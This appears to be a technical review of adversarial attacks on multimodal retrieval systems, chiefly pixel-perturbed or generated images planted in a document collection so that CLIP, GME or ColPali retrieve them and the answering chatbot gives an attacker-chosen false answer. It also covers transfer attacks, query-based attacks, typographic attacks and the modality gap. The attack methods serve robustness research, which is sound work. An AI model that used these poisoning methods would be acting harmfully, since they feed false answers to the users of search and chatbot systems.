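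Results on photographs suggest that CLIP's weakness isn't confined to documents. The adversarial hubs described earlier also ranked first for most captions when OpenCLIP searched a collection of ordinary photographs. However, those hubs had twice the budget, and nobody has built them for GME. GME also handles photographs, so running the universal attack on both models with ordinary photographs and captions would remove CLIP's disadvantage with documents. ColPali is less suitable for this test because it was trained for document pages.

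ColPali's higher image resolution should, if anything, make it easier to attack, since it processes pages at 448 × 448 pixels, four times as many pixels as this version of CLIP.

### Competition between ranking and answering

The need to also control the chatbot's answer may have made the images rank lower, and there are signs that the two goals conflict in ColPali. On the second dataset, the one-query image ranked first in every model, but the one built for ColPali controlled the answer much less well. Control is measured by the similarity between the chatbot's answer and the one the attacker wanted, where 1 means a match.

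| Embedder the image was built for | Ranked first | Mean similarity to the desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0.79–1.00 |
| GME | 100% | 0.78–0.97 |
| ColPali | 100% | 0.40–0.46 |

For this measure, Shereen and colleagues gave the image directly to the answering model, so ColPali's search didn't affect the result. The changes needed to rank first in ColPali must have made it harder to control the answer. The same thing happened in the earlier version's five-query attack, where the image ranked first in ColPali for all five queries but the similarity to the desired answer was only 0.10.

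The two goals sometimes conflict less than this. Ju and colleagues covered different parts of an image to see which mattered for retrieval and which for captioning, and found that the sensitive regions only partly overlapped.

Competition between the answer and ranking goals doesn't seem to be the main reason for the universal attack's zeros. On the reworded questions, images built for GME had a mean similarity to the desired answer of 0.89 to 1.00, but they never ranked first. At 1.00, the answer goal is essentially complete and its gradient is small, so most of the remaining steps should go toward improving the ranking. For ColPali with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the similarity was 1.00 and the image also never ranked first. A universal attack on ranking alone would still be a stronger test, and it would take less compute.

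Shereen and colleagues look for the cause elsewhere, in how the newer models arrange their embeddings and, for ColPali, partly in MaxSim.

### Whether the code enforces the budget

The printed update rule limits each step instead of the total change. The steps are never larger than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level out of 255, so this limit would have no effect.

The attack on CLIP did worse at budgets below 8/255, which suggests that the code does limit the total change. Under the printed rule, every budget of at least one brightness level would have given the same result, because none would have restricted a step. Shereen and colleagues also show an altered page that looks almost the same as the original.

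The study's released code, the Alan Turing Institute's *mumoRAG-attacks*, saves the adversarial images in a separate folder. Anyone who reruns an attack can check the attacker's budget by measuring the largest pixel difference between the saved image and its starting page. An error in the budget would have a limited effect on the comparison, because all three models were attacked under the same rule. If the budget was in fact larger, the attack's failure against GME and ColPali would be stronger evidence that those models are robust.

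### Why another study reports 26.4% for ColPali

A universal attack by Zhuang and colleagues put a page in ColPali's top ten for 26.4% of new questions. This seems to contradict the zeros above, though the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shereen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change to each pixel value | none, within the valid range | 8/255 |
| Goal | ranking | ranking and the chatbot's answer |
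| Steps | 3,000 | 250 |
| Questions used to build the image | about 30,000 | 80 |
| Pages in the collection | 1.2 million | 1,000 |
| First place in ColPali | 10.3% | 0% |

The cutoff explains some of the difference, since the zeros are rates of ranking first. Even if the true rate in the smaller study were also 10.3%, a test with 20 questions would produce no successes about 11% of the time.

Collection size works in the other direction and matters more, so the two results are further apart than they look. The page made by Zhuang and colleagues reached ColPali's top 100 for 52.0% of questions. By the same reasoning as for DSE earlier, a page that ranks so high among 1.2 million would nearly always be in the top five of a random 1,000. Their attack should therefore reach the top five for at least half of such questions in a collection as small as the one Shereen and colleagues used, whose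 own attack did so for 10% in the earlier version.

The pixel budget is the most likely reason, since the universal attacks by Zhuang and colleagues also worked poorly when they restricted the changes to the page. The larger set of training questions and the longer run probably also helped.

The studies overlap only on the ViDoRe dataset about artificial intelligence, the main dataset here, where Zhuang and colleagues also planted their Wikipedia-trained page. It reached ColPali's top five for 12% of questions, close to the 10% in the earlier version of the other study. Zhuang and colleagues could change the pixels freely but had trained their page on the wrong kind of question, while the attacker in the other study had suitable questions but could change the pixels only slightly. The Wikipedia results suggest that an attacker with suitable questions and no limit on pixel changes would probably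 do much better than either.

A universal attack on ColPali is possible if visible damage to the page doesn't matter, but nobody has yet made one work reliably at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Raising the budget in steps for all three models, with the same questions and an attack on ranking alone, would show how much more change GME and ColPali can withstand than CLIP.

### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have attacked both CLIP and a VLM-based embedder with pixel perturbations designed for each model. The November 2026 work by Ju and colleagues is the closest in method. It also tests BLIP and CoCa, which can be used for both search and captioning, but none of its five retrievers is fine-tuned from a modern VLM such as Qwen2-VL.

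*Vis-Poison* includes a newer embedder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, but its attacker makes visible edits instead of using the embedder's gradients. An embedder that ranks an edited picture highly may be matching its content correctly, so a successful attack is weak evidence of how well the embedder resists small pixel changes. The white-box comparison of CLIP with newer embedders therefore still depends on one research group's tests of two newer models on two small document datasets, and other embedders have since surpassed both models in search quality.

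## Attacks made without access to the model

An attacker who lacks the embedder's weights has three options. They can build the image using a different embedder and hope that it also works on the target. If the target's owner offers an interface that returns embeddings, the attacker can submit altered images to it and keep the changes that help. They can also make an image that visibly contains the words people search for, rather than hiding the changes.

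### Images built on one embedder and tried on another

Shereen and colleagues built images using CLIP, GME or ColPali and planted them in search systems that used one of the other two models. In the published version of the paper, no system retrieved any of these images. With only five runs per pair of models, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 52% for any one pair.

The transfer tests in the 2025 version show less than they seem to. One-query attacks have a 0% success rate even when the embedder stays the same and only the answering model changes. The answering model doesn't affect the ranking, and the same attacks had a 100% success rate in the main test, so the transfer figures probably describe questions the attacker wasn't targeting. Of the universal images, only those built on CLIP are useful for judging transfer, because the others didn't rank first even in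 the model they were built on. The CLIP images never ranked first in GME or ColPali, and reached GME's top five for at most 5% of questions.

An attacker who suspects that the target is one of a few public models can craft a single adversarial image using all of them. This helped only when the target was one of those models, and the benefit varied. The table shows how often such an image ranked first.

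| Image built on | Version | Queries targeted | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and GME | 2025 | one | 100% | 100% | – |
| All three | 2025 | one | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 2026 | one | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| CLIP and GME | 2025 | all | 90% | 0% | – |
| All three | 2025 | all | 25% | 0% | 0% |

An attack on several models at once has to use the same small pixel changes against all of them, so strengthening it against one model can weaken it against another. When ColPali was added to the attack, the one-query image no longer ranked first in GME, though in the 2025 version it still ranked in the top five. A MaxSim total can be many times larger than a cosine, so ColPali's loss might outweigh the others if the attacker simply adds the losses. This can't fully explain the result, because the 2025 version used a cosine for all three models and the attack on GME still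 weakened.

### Hubs that transfer and hubs that don't

The adversarial hubs described earlier, single images that rank first for most captions, transferred far better in some cases. Zhang, Suya and colleagues built each hub on three of their four encoders and tried it on the fourth. Captions have different embeddings in each encoder, so the attack computes a separate average caption embedding $c_i$ for every encoder $f_i$ and minimises

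$$L(x')=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\big(f_i(x'),\,c_i\big)$$

The next table compares these hubs with white-box hubs and with hubs built by querying the target, a method explained below. All had a budget of 16/255, twice the budget Shereen and colleagues used.

| Target | White-box: first place | Transfer: first place | Transfer: top ten | Querying: first place | Querying: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
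| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 22.9% |

The two high transfer rates are close to white-box results. ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP's image encoder, so a hub built on either model is already optimised for an encoder very similar to the other's. The ResNet-50 version was the easiest encoder to attack with access to its weights and the hardest to attack without it, so white-box vulnerability does not predict vulnerability to transfer attacks.

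The failed hubs came closer to the captions as a group, but not close enough to outrank the best-matching photograph for each one. Their median rank among 5,000 photographs was 597 in AudioCLIP and 764 in the ResNet-50 version, compared with about 2,500 for a random image.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues also attacked an image-search demo from Pinecone, a vector database company. The demo uses an unspecified version of CLIP. Hubs built on OpenCLIP's transformer reached the top five results for 31.7% of query photographs, compared with 61.0% in OpenCLIP itself. The collection had only 200 images, so an image ranked at random would reach the top five for 2.5% of queries.

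### Whether architecture or training data explains transfer

Zhang, Suya and colleagues conclude that similar architecture is critical for attacks to transfer between models. Their results fit this, but the two models between which attacks transferred well share much more than an architecture, so the experiment can't show which shared feature matters.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests two versions of OpenAI's CLIP, one with a transformer and one with a convolutional network (ResNet-101), and two other image-text models, ALBEF and TCL. The attack changes pixels by at most 2/255 and replaces one word of the text. It succeeds when the model no longer returns the right match first. The table gives success rates for text queries that search for images.

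| Built on | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, ResNet-101 | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | 100.0% | 84.7% | 49.9% | 53.0% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 75.2% | 100.0% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| ALBEF | 69.9% | 72.5% | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| TCL | 67.1% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 99.9% |

Attacks transfer better between the two CLIP models than from either to ALBEF or TCL. The CLIP models have very different image networks but the same training data and loss, so training seems to matter as well as architecture. Attacks built on ALBEF or TCL succeeded against CLIP 67% to 72% of the time, but attacks built on CLIP succeeded against ALBEF and TCL only 42% to 53% of the time. CLIP may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks, or ALBEF and TCL may be better models to build attacks on.

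Much of this success comes from the changed word, which someone who plants an image in a search system can't control. Between CLIP's transformer version and TCL, the full attack succeeded 53.0% of the time, while changing only the pixels succeeded 18.7% of the time. The pixel-only rate fell to 9.1% without two techniques that aid transfer. One applies random crops, shifts and noise while building the image, and the other tries mixtures of gradients from earlier steps. Shereen and colleagues describe neither technique, so a stronger attack might have transferred more images between their embedders.

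Using more source models helps considerably. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, created a single pattern of pixel changes, up to 12/255, that damages any image to which the attacker adds it. They drew on as many as 64 CLIP-type encoders, but used only a few at each step, choosing those with the highest values of

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder *i* has withstood the pattern, $n_i$ is how often the attack has used that encoder, and *n* is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the second favours those the attack has rarely used. The pattern was then tested on nine encoders outside the pool, including one trained with SigLIP's loss.

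| Encoders in the pool | Average relative fall in classification accuracy | Relative fall in recall at 1, text-to-image search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 65.8% |

Selecting encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, close to the formula's 69.2%, so most of the gain comes from having a varied pool. Patterns built on convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, while patterns built on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. Shen and colleagues' two CLIP models show the same asymmetry. The encoders the formula chose most often had varied training data, which again suggests that architecture and training data both matter.

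The pattern also reduced the quality of VLMs' image captions, by between 28.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 64.1% for BLIP-2, even though the attack used none of the VLMs' own encoders. All four VLMs tested have CLIP-type image encoders, so the damage probably occurs through those encoders.

These figures measure damage, but an attacker who wants an image to appear for a chosen query has to steer the image towards that query. Huang and colleagues also built patterns that pull every image towards one chosen text, and they report findings consistent with those for damage. Shereen and colleagues' zeros may therefore be due more to how different their three models are than to a barrier between CLIP and newer embedders. CLIP, GME and ColPali differ in architecture, training data and loss, and they process images at different sizes. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel fine-grained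 changes made for another size.

Attacks may also fail to transfer between models that share a base model. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025), which studies CLIP and models adapted from it for other tasks, finds that existing attacks do not work well on both fine-grained and traditional tasks. For newer embedders, a useful test would be whether attacks transfer between GME and the DSE model that Zhuang and colleagues attacked, since both start from the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Another would be to craft adversarial images on SigLIP and try them on ColPali. None of these studies ran either test.

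### Querying the target's embedding interface

Some companies sell access to an embedding model without releasing its weights. Google, for example, sells an embedding service that the retailer Wayfair uses for its search by image. Anyone with access to the service can submit an altered image, receive its embedding and calculate how well it matches sample queries.

Without access to the model, an attacker can replace the gradient with trial and error. Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time would take 150,528 requests for one step on a 224 × 224 colour image. Zhang, Suya and colleagues instead adapted Square Attack, a random search that changes square regions of the image and keeps a change if the similarity rises. They allowed 100,000 requests per hub.

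The method worked to some extent on every encoder, and best on the two where transfer had failed, but its results were far below those of white-box attacks (see the hub table). An attacker could combine the methods by starting from an image built on other models and refining it with requests. Zhang, Suya and colleagues leave this to future work. They also tested a hard task, matching thousands of captions at once. Matching a single query should take fewer requests, though they didn't measure this.

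None of these studies tested the method on GME or ColPali. Both have public weights, so an attacker who knows that a system uses one of them can run a white-box attack instead. The method matters more for closed embedders, but their owners can limit the number of requests or watch for long runs of nearly identical images.

### Images that contain the words of the query

The simplest attack worked better on the newer embedders than any transfer attack did. Shereen and colleagues asked an image generator for a picture that the system would retrieve for a given question and that would lead the answering model to a given false answer. In the prompt, they named the dataset, the embedder and the answering model, and said that the picture didn't have to look like a document page.

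When the attack targeted a single question, images generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in every trial with CLIP and GME and in 60% of trials with ColPali. The table also shows results for harder versions of the task.

| Questions targeted | Generator | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Two, each with its own answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 50% | 50% |
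| Two, each with its own answer | GPT-5 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Five related (2025 version) | GPT-4o | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All (2025 version) | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the published version, generated pictures nearly always failed with five related questions and also failed as universal attacks. A picture can fit the wording of one or two questions, but not every question people might ask.

Printed words work against document embedders because these models have to recognize text in images. They are trained to give a high score to a page that contains the answer to a query, and such a page usually shares words with the query. A picture that displays the question in large letters is therefore an excellent match. With MaxSim, each word of the query can match its counterpart in the picture. The embedder measures relevance and cannot distinguish a true answer printed beside the question from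 a false one.

CLIP can read large lettering, but its resolution is too low to read much of the body text on the genuine pages. This may be why generated pictures outrank the correct page so easily. ColPali can read the genuine page, so the planted picture faces stronger competition. The attack succeeded against ColPali in three of five trials (60%), but five trials are too few to show that ColPali is safer.

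Readable text also works across different answering models. In the 2025 version, when the picture was generated by GPT-4o, the chatbot's reply had a similarity of 0.79 to 1.00 to the false answer, whichever answering model it used. For images with hidden pixel changes, the similarity was only 0.37 to 0.60 when the answering model wasn't the one they were built for. But anyone who looks at a generated picture can read the text, and the attacker needs to know roughly how people will phrase the question.

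### Misleading text in photographs

Researchers have known since 2021 that text in a photograph can cause CLIP to misclassify it. In a typographic attack, someone adds such text deliberately. For example, if they put a label reading "pizza" on a dog, CLIP may classify the picture as pizza. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this weakness to CLIP's reliance on text as its training signal.

Typographic attacks, which add misleading words to an image, also affect many models other than CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models and found an average accuracy drop of 26%. Digitally added words had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so an attacker can use a printed sticker. The study also describes SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model chooses wording and a position that look natural in the scene.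 Text added without such care is easy to spot. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own attack, which used only single words.

Even hidden changes to an image may exploit this sensitivity to writing. Many of the patterns that Huang and colleagues produced contain shapes that resemble nonsensical text, although they designed the attack only to make models fail.

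These studies measure classification and similar tasks, so they don't show how often a label would move a photograph to the top of a search. *Dyslexify* defends CLIP by finding the parts that respond to writing and suppressing them, without further training. Other defences retrain the model, add a learned token to the text prompt or filter the embedding. Ignoring writing can be reasonable when an embedder is used for a collection of photographs, but it would make a document embedder useless.

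## The separation of images and texts as an explanation

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. Shereen and colleagues suggest that this is why one altered image could rank first for almost every query in CLIP but not in GME or ColPali. If all the queries lie together in one region, an image moved into that region is close to all of them. The two newer models seem to mix images and queries, which would leave the attacker no single region to target. The idea is plausible, but it conflates how far the images are from the queries with how tightly the queries cluster, and the clustering matters more for a universal attack.

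### What the modality gap is and how it arises

Researchers call the separation the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues were the first to describe it, in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They measured it as the vector $\vec{\Delta}=\bar{x}-\bar{y}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average image embedding and $\bar{y}$ the average text embedding.

In CLIP, whose embeddings all have length 1, this vector has a length of 0.82 for 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions. Some researchers define the modality gap more broadly. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes it as images and texts occupying distinct regions instead of mixing fully, which can happen even when the two averages coincide. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports both the distance between the averages and the Wasserstein distance,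 which compares the whole distributions.

Liang and colleagues begin their explanation of the gap with the "cone effect", a deep network's tendency to produce embeddings that all point in similar directions, even before training. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine between two embeddings is 0.99, and the network produces a cone even when its inputs are random noise instead of photographs. CLIP's image and text networks start from different random weights, so their embeddings start in different cones. Contrastive training then brings each image closer to its own text than to other texts, but it can do so without bringing the cones together.

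Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training, mismatched pairs and flaws in the training data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment without the usual suspected causes. A gap remained after training, so the paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself.

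The temperature, which is the inverse of the scale *t* in CLIP's loss, has a large effect on the gap between images and texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) compares two versions of the same CLIP model, one fine-tuned at a temperature of 0.01 and the other at 1. The gap on COCO is 0.88 for the first and 0.007 for the second.

GME processes images and text with the same language model, so it doesn't start with two separate cones and might be expected to have a smaller gap. However, Shereen and colleagues don't report measuring the gap in GME or ColPali. Newer models can still have a gap. According to *Fill the Gap* (2025), LLM2CLIP, which combines CLIP with a large language model, doesn't fully align images with texts.

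### The plots behind the hypothesis

Shereen and colleagues base their explanation on UMAP plots of the first 100 samples from their main dataset. UMAP draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. CLIP's queries and pages form two distinct clusters in the plots, while those of GME and ColPali do not. The researchers conclude that the newer models have no single area containing all the queries, which makes it "difficult, if not impossible" to create an image close to all of them.

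The UMAP plots are weak evidence for this. UMAP doesn't reliably preserve the size of clusters or the distances between them, so the plots can't show whether GME's queries are more spread out than CLIP's. They mostly show which points are nearest neighbours. In CLIP, two unrelated captions typically have a higher cosine similarity than a caption and its own photograph, so most of a caption's nearest neighbours are other captions, and UMAP draws the captions as a separate group. If an embedder placed each query closer to its page than to other queries, UMAP would mix queries and pages, even if every embedding lay in one narrow cone.

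Another problem with ColPali's plot is that half of each distance comes from a score that doesn't affect the search ranking. UMAP needs a single distance between each pair of items, but ColPali represents each item by many vectors, so Shereen and colleagues averaged two MaxSim scores. The score used in search finds the best match on the page for each query token, and the other finds the best match in the query for each page vector.

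The sample also consists entirely of questions about artificial intelligence. The comparison covers only three models, so any other difference between CLIP and the two newer models would fit the attack results equally well.

### How close one image can be to many queries

For single-vector embedders, a calculation can replace the plots. Let $c$ be the average of *n* query embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_n$, each of length 1. As in the hub attack, an image embedding *v* of length 1 has an average cosine of $v\cdot c$ with the queries, which can't exceed the length of *c*. If *r* is the average cosine between two different queries, then

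$$\lVert c\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_i\cdot q_j=r+\frac{1-r}{n}$$

because each query has a cosine of 1 with itself. With many queries, the highest possible average cosine is therefore about $\sqrt{r}$. The table applies the formula to two invented embedders, one with tightly clustered queries and one with spread-out queries.

| Queries to match | Highest average cosine if *r* = 0.6 | Highest average cosine if *r* = 0.1 |
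|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Very many | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Suppose each query has a cosine of 0.5 with its right page in both embedders. One image can in principle outscore the right pages for all queries if the queries cluster tightly, but not if they are spread out. For example, if every pair of queries had a cosine of 0.1, an image could outscore the right pages for at most five queries. Spread-out queries would produce the pattern seen in GME and ColPali, where an attacker can often steer the results for one query but not for all.

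The scores of the correct pages matter just as much. If those pages scored 0.25, a single image could outscore them in both embedders, but if they scored 0.85, an image that had to match five or more queries could not outscore them in either.

The modality gap doesn't appear in this calculation. It is related to the clustering of the queries by

$$\lVert\vec{\Delta}\rVert^2=r_{II}+r_{QQ}-2\,r_{IQ}$$

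where $r_{II}$, $r_{QQ}$ and $r_{IQ}$ are the average cosines between two images, between two queries, and between an image and a query, for large collections. Only $r_{QQ}$ determines how close one image can be to all the queries. Four more invented embedders show that the gap and this limit can vary independently:

| Embedder | $r_{II}$ | $r_{QQ}$ | $r_{IQ}$ | Gap | Highest average cosine with all queries |
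|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |

Even if a UMAP plot showed B's images and queries thoroughly mixed, one image could still be as close to all of B's queries as to all of A's. Whether that image would rank first depends on how high the right pages score.

In CLIP, the queries cluster tightly. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between COCO captions at the final layer of its text encoder, which limits a single embedding's average cosine with those captions to about 0.71. In the hub experiments, photographs had an average cosine of only 0.31 with their own captions. That figure is for ImageBind, a close relative of CLIP, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference is large. An attacker who could place an embedding anywhere would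 easily score higher than the true matches. The hub itself averaged only 0.39, so the encoder and the pixel budget probably limited it more than the arrangement of the captions did.

The gap can still help an attacker by keeping the scores of true matches low. The average squared distance between matching pairs can't be smaller than the squared length of their average difference $\vec{\Delta}$, so their average cosine can't exceed $1-\lVert\vec{\Delta}\rVert^2/2$. For CLIP this limit is 0.66. True matches score far below that, so the gap can't be the only reason their scores are low.

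None of this applies directly to ColPali. It represents a page with about a thousand vectors, and different query tokens can match different vectors, so the limit for a single vector is too strict. Even if ColPali's queries are widely spread, that alone doesn't prove that a universal image is impossible.

### What text retrievers suggest

Text-only retrievers have no gap between images and texts, but their vulnerability also varies widely. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine of them by adding a string of words to a planted passage, optimised to move the passage's embedding towards the average embedding of the target queries. Retrievers with more concentrated embeddings tended to be easier to attack. *MemPoison* (2026), which attacks the memory of AI agents, reports the same trend across text embedders. These are correlations among a few models, but they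 show that clustering may matter even without a modality gap.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results also show why clustering isn't enough. In E5, one of the text retrievers, an unoptimised passage had an average cosine of 0.69 with unrelated queries but never reached the top ten, so genuine answers must have scored higher. In another retriever, the average was about zero, and the passage didn't reach the top ten either.

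Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a "perfect" attack to find out how much of a retriever's resistance comes from the arrangement of its embeddings. They inserted the average query embedding directly into the index, without looking for a text that would produce it. On queries about a single concept, their real attack achieved most of the simulated attack's success in every model, so the arrangement of the embeddings limited the attack more than the difficulty of finding suitable words did. Nobody appears to have run this simulation on CLIP, GME or ColPali.

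### Why contrastive training keeps the gap

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, give a more detailed account of how training preserves the gap. They treat the embeddings as points that training can move freely. For a contrastive loss like CLIP's, each step of gradient descent moves the text embedding $y_i$ in the direction

$$(x_i-y_i)-\sum_{k}\frac{Q^x(k,i)+Q^y(k,i)}{2}\,(x_k-y_i)$$

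The first term pulls the text towards its own image. The sum pushes it away from all the images, most strongly from those the model confuses with the right one. $Q^x(k,i)$ is the probability the model assigns to text *i* when it retrieves the text for image *k*, and $Q^y(k,i)$ is the probability it assigns to image *k* when it retrieves the image for text *i*.

Suppose that the images all have the same position *a* along the direction of the gap, and the texts all have position *b*. The movement of text *i* along the gap is then

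$$\frac{(a-b)(1-S_i)}{2},\qquad S_i=\sum_k Q^x(k,i)$$

$S_i$ is the total probability that text *i* receives from all the images, and its average over the texts is 1. Early in training, texts slightly closer to the images receive more than 1 and move away from them, while texts further away receive less than 1 and move toward them. The texts therefore end up at the same position along the gap, and so do the images. This is the first theorem, which assumes that each group starts as a tight cluster far from the other.

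Once every text and image receives a total of exactly 1, the pull and the push cancel along the gap, so the gap remains while training continues to match images with texts in the other directions. This second theorem assumes that the totals stay at 1, which was approximately true in the later stages of Chowers and colleagues' simulations. The gap ends up at right angles to the differences among the images and among the texts. Measurements show that this is nearly true of several real models too.

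The totals also explain why the gap closed in one simulation, which Chowers and colleagues started with no variation along the gap but with unequal totals. Points near the middle of each group moved away from the other group faster than those at the edges. This broke up the alignment, and training eventually removed the gap.

### Closing the gap makes matches steadier under random noise

A gap at right angles to the texts does not affect which text is nearest to an image, because moving all the texts along the gap changes the image's squared distance to each by the same amount. But the gap does affect how easily noise can change this. Let $x_1$ be the nearest text to an image, $x_2$ a competing text, and $y$ the position of the image measured from the midpoint between them. The nearest text leads by $(x_1-x_2)\cdot y$. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every component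 of both texts changes this lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\lVert y\rVert$. Closing the gap shortens $y$ without changing the lead, so the noise is less likely to change which text is nearest.

In an invented example, an image is 1.1 from the midpoint between two texts, and a gap of 0.8 accounts for much of that distance. The right text leads by 0.05. With σ at 0.025, the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 0.039, so the wrong text ranks first about 10% of the time. Closing the gap reduces the distance to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.027, which lowers the error rate to about 3%.

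Chowers and colleagues turn this into a step that needs no retraining. They compute the gap vector *g*, remove the part of it that lies along the directions *V* in which the embeddings to be searched vary, and shift those embeddings by what is left:

$$g'=g-VV^{\top}g$$

Removing that part matters because shifting along *g* without removing it can raise or lower a model's accuracy. If the gap is far from a right angle, little of it remains after the removal, so the shift has little effect. In that case, a variant allows some movement in directions where the embeddings vary only slightly, but this lowers accuracy somewhat.

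They tested the step on several CLIP-type models with three kinds of disturbance:

- **Gaussian noise.** The more of the gap they closed, the more often the nearest text stayed the same, both in zero-shot classification and in multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy without noise didn't change. Widening the gap made the matches less stable.
- **Quantisation.** Search systems often round embeddings to save storage. Closing the gap before rounding greatly reduced the number of changed matches.
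- **Rephrasing.** They replaced correct answers with other accepted answers and drew new wrong answers at random. Closing the gap raised accuracy here too, although rephrasing doesn't fit the theory. It tends to shift many texts in the same direction, within the region that the texts already occupy.

The study didn't test pixel changes chosen by an attacker. Random changes to an embedding, like random changes to pixels, have far less effect than chosen ones of the same size. In an embedding with 512 components, noise with σ = 0.025 has a length of about 0.57 but typically changes the cosine with a given text by only about 0.025. If an attacker could move the embedding the same distance in the direction of that text's embedding, the dot product would rise by about 0.57. Better stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to PGD.

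The theory suggests one way the gap could help a universal attack, though Chowers and colleagues don't discuss it. An altered image that crosses the gap moves closer to every text. CLIP's average image and average text embeddings are about equally far from the origin, so crossing the whole gap would raise the cosine with every caption by about 0.34 (half of 0.82²) if nothing else changed. That increase is larger than the average score of a true match in the hub experiments. If the operator closed the gap by shifting all the stored images towards the texts, genuine images would get the same benefit, and an altered image that had already crossed would overshoot. An attacker who knew about the shift could allow for it when building the image, but crossing the gap would no longer give that image an advantage over genuine ones.

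### Where along the gap an altered image works best

An attack on a CLIP-type encoder can move an image's embedding across the gap between the image and text regions. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, altered photographs to match a randomly chosen class description, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and tracked each embedding's position between the two regions. An ordinary attack moved the embedding towards the text side as its cosine similarity to the target rose. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the one used to compare CLIP with GME and ColPali.

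Crossing the gap wasn't always the best strategy. Sawai and Zhou passed the altered embeddings to captioning models and counted a success when the target was among the ten classes closest to the generated caption, out of 1,000. A higher cosine with the target didn't always produce more successes. Their attack, GapAttack, therefore adds a second term that keeps the embedding nearer to the image side:

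$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; f(x+\delta)\cdot g(y)+\lambda\,\big(g(y)-f(x+\delta)\big)\cdot\hat{g}$$

Here $f(x+\delta)$ and $g(y)$ are the embeddings of the altered image and the target text, and $\hat{g}$ is a unit vector pointing from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. The value of λ was chosen so that altered images had the same average position along this direction as ordinary ones, which gave 0.5 for CLIP. The table shows the share of 350 photographs for which the caption matched the target, at the level of alignment that worked best for each attack.

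| Attack on CLIP | Captioner trained on COCO | Captioner trained on Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the target only | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Alignment, with a random direction in place of the gap | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| GapAttack (image side) | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| Alignment, with a push to the text side | 36.0% | 38.6% |

The random direction did worse than alignment alone, so the improvement depends on the direction of the gap and not just on having an extra term. Doubling λ to 1.0 lowered the best result on the COCO captioner. The captioners in the table were trained on image embeddings, which may be why they handle embeddings from the text side poorly. But the image side also worked better with a captioner trained on text embeddings (72.0% success compared with 57.4%), so this can't be the whole explanation.

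Sawai and Zhou used altered images to search a collection of 1,000 photographs, with ImageBind as the embedder. Across nine levels of cosine similarity to the target text, GapAttack did better than alignment alone at three, equally well at one and worse at five. At a cosine of 0.3, GapAttack found the target class in 17% of cases, compared with 14% for alignment alone. At 0.7, it did so in 53% of cases, compared with 62% for alignment alone.

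This test reverses the roles in a planted-image attack, where the query is a text and the altered image is one of the candidates. A search system that ranks by cosine similarity does not penalize an image for leaving the image region, because it has no decoder that might mishandle an unusual embedding. Crossing the gap between images and texts should therefore help a universal attack on CLIP, even though it makes captioning attacks less successful.

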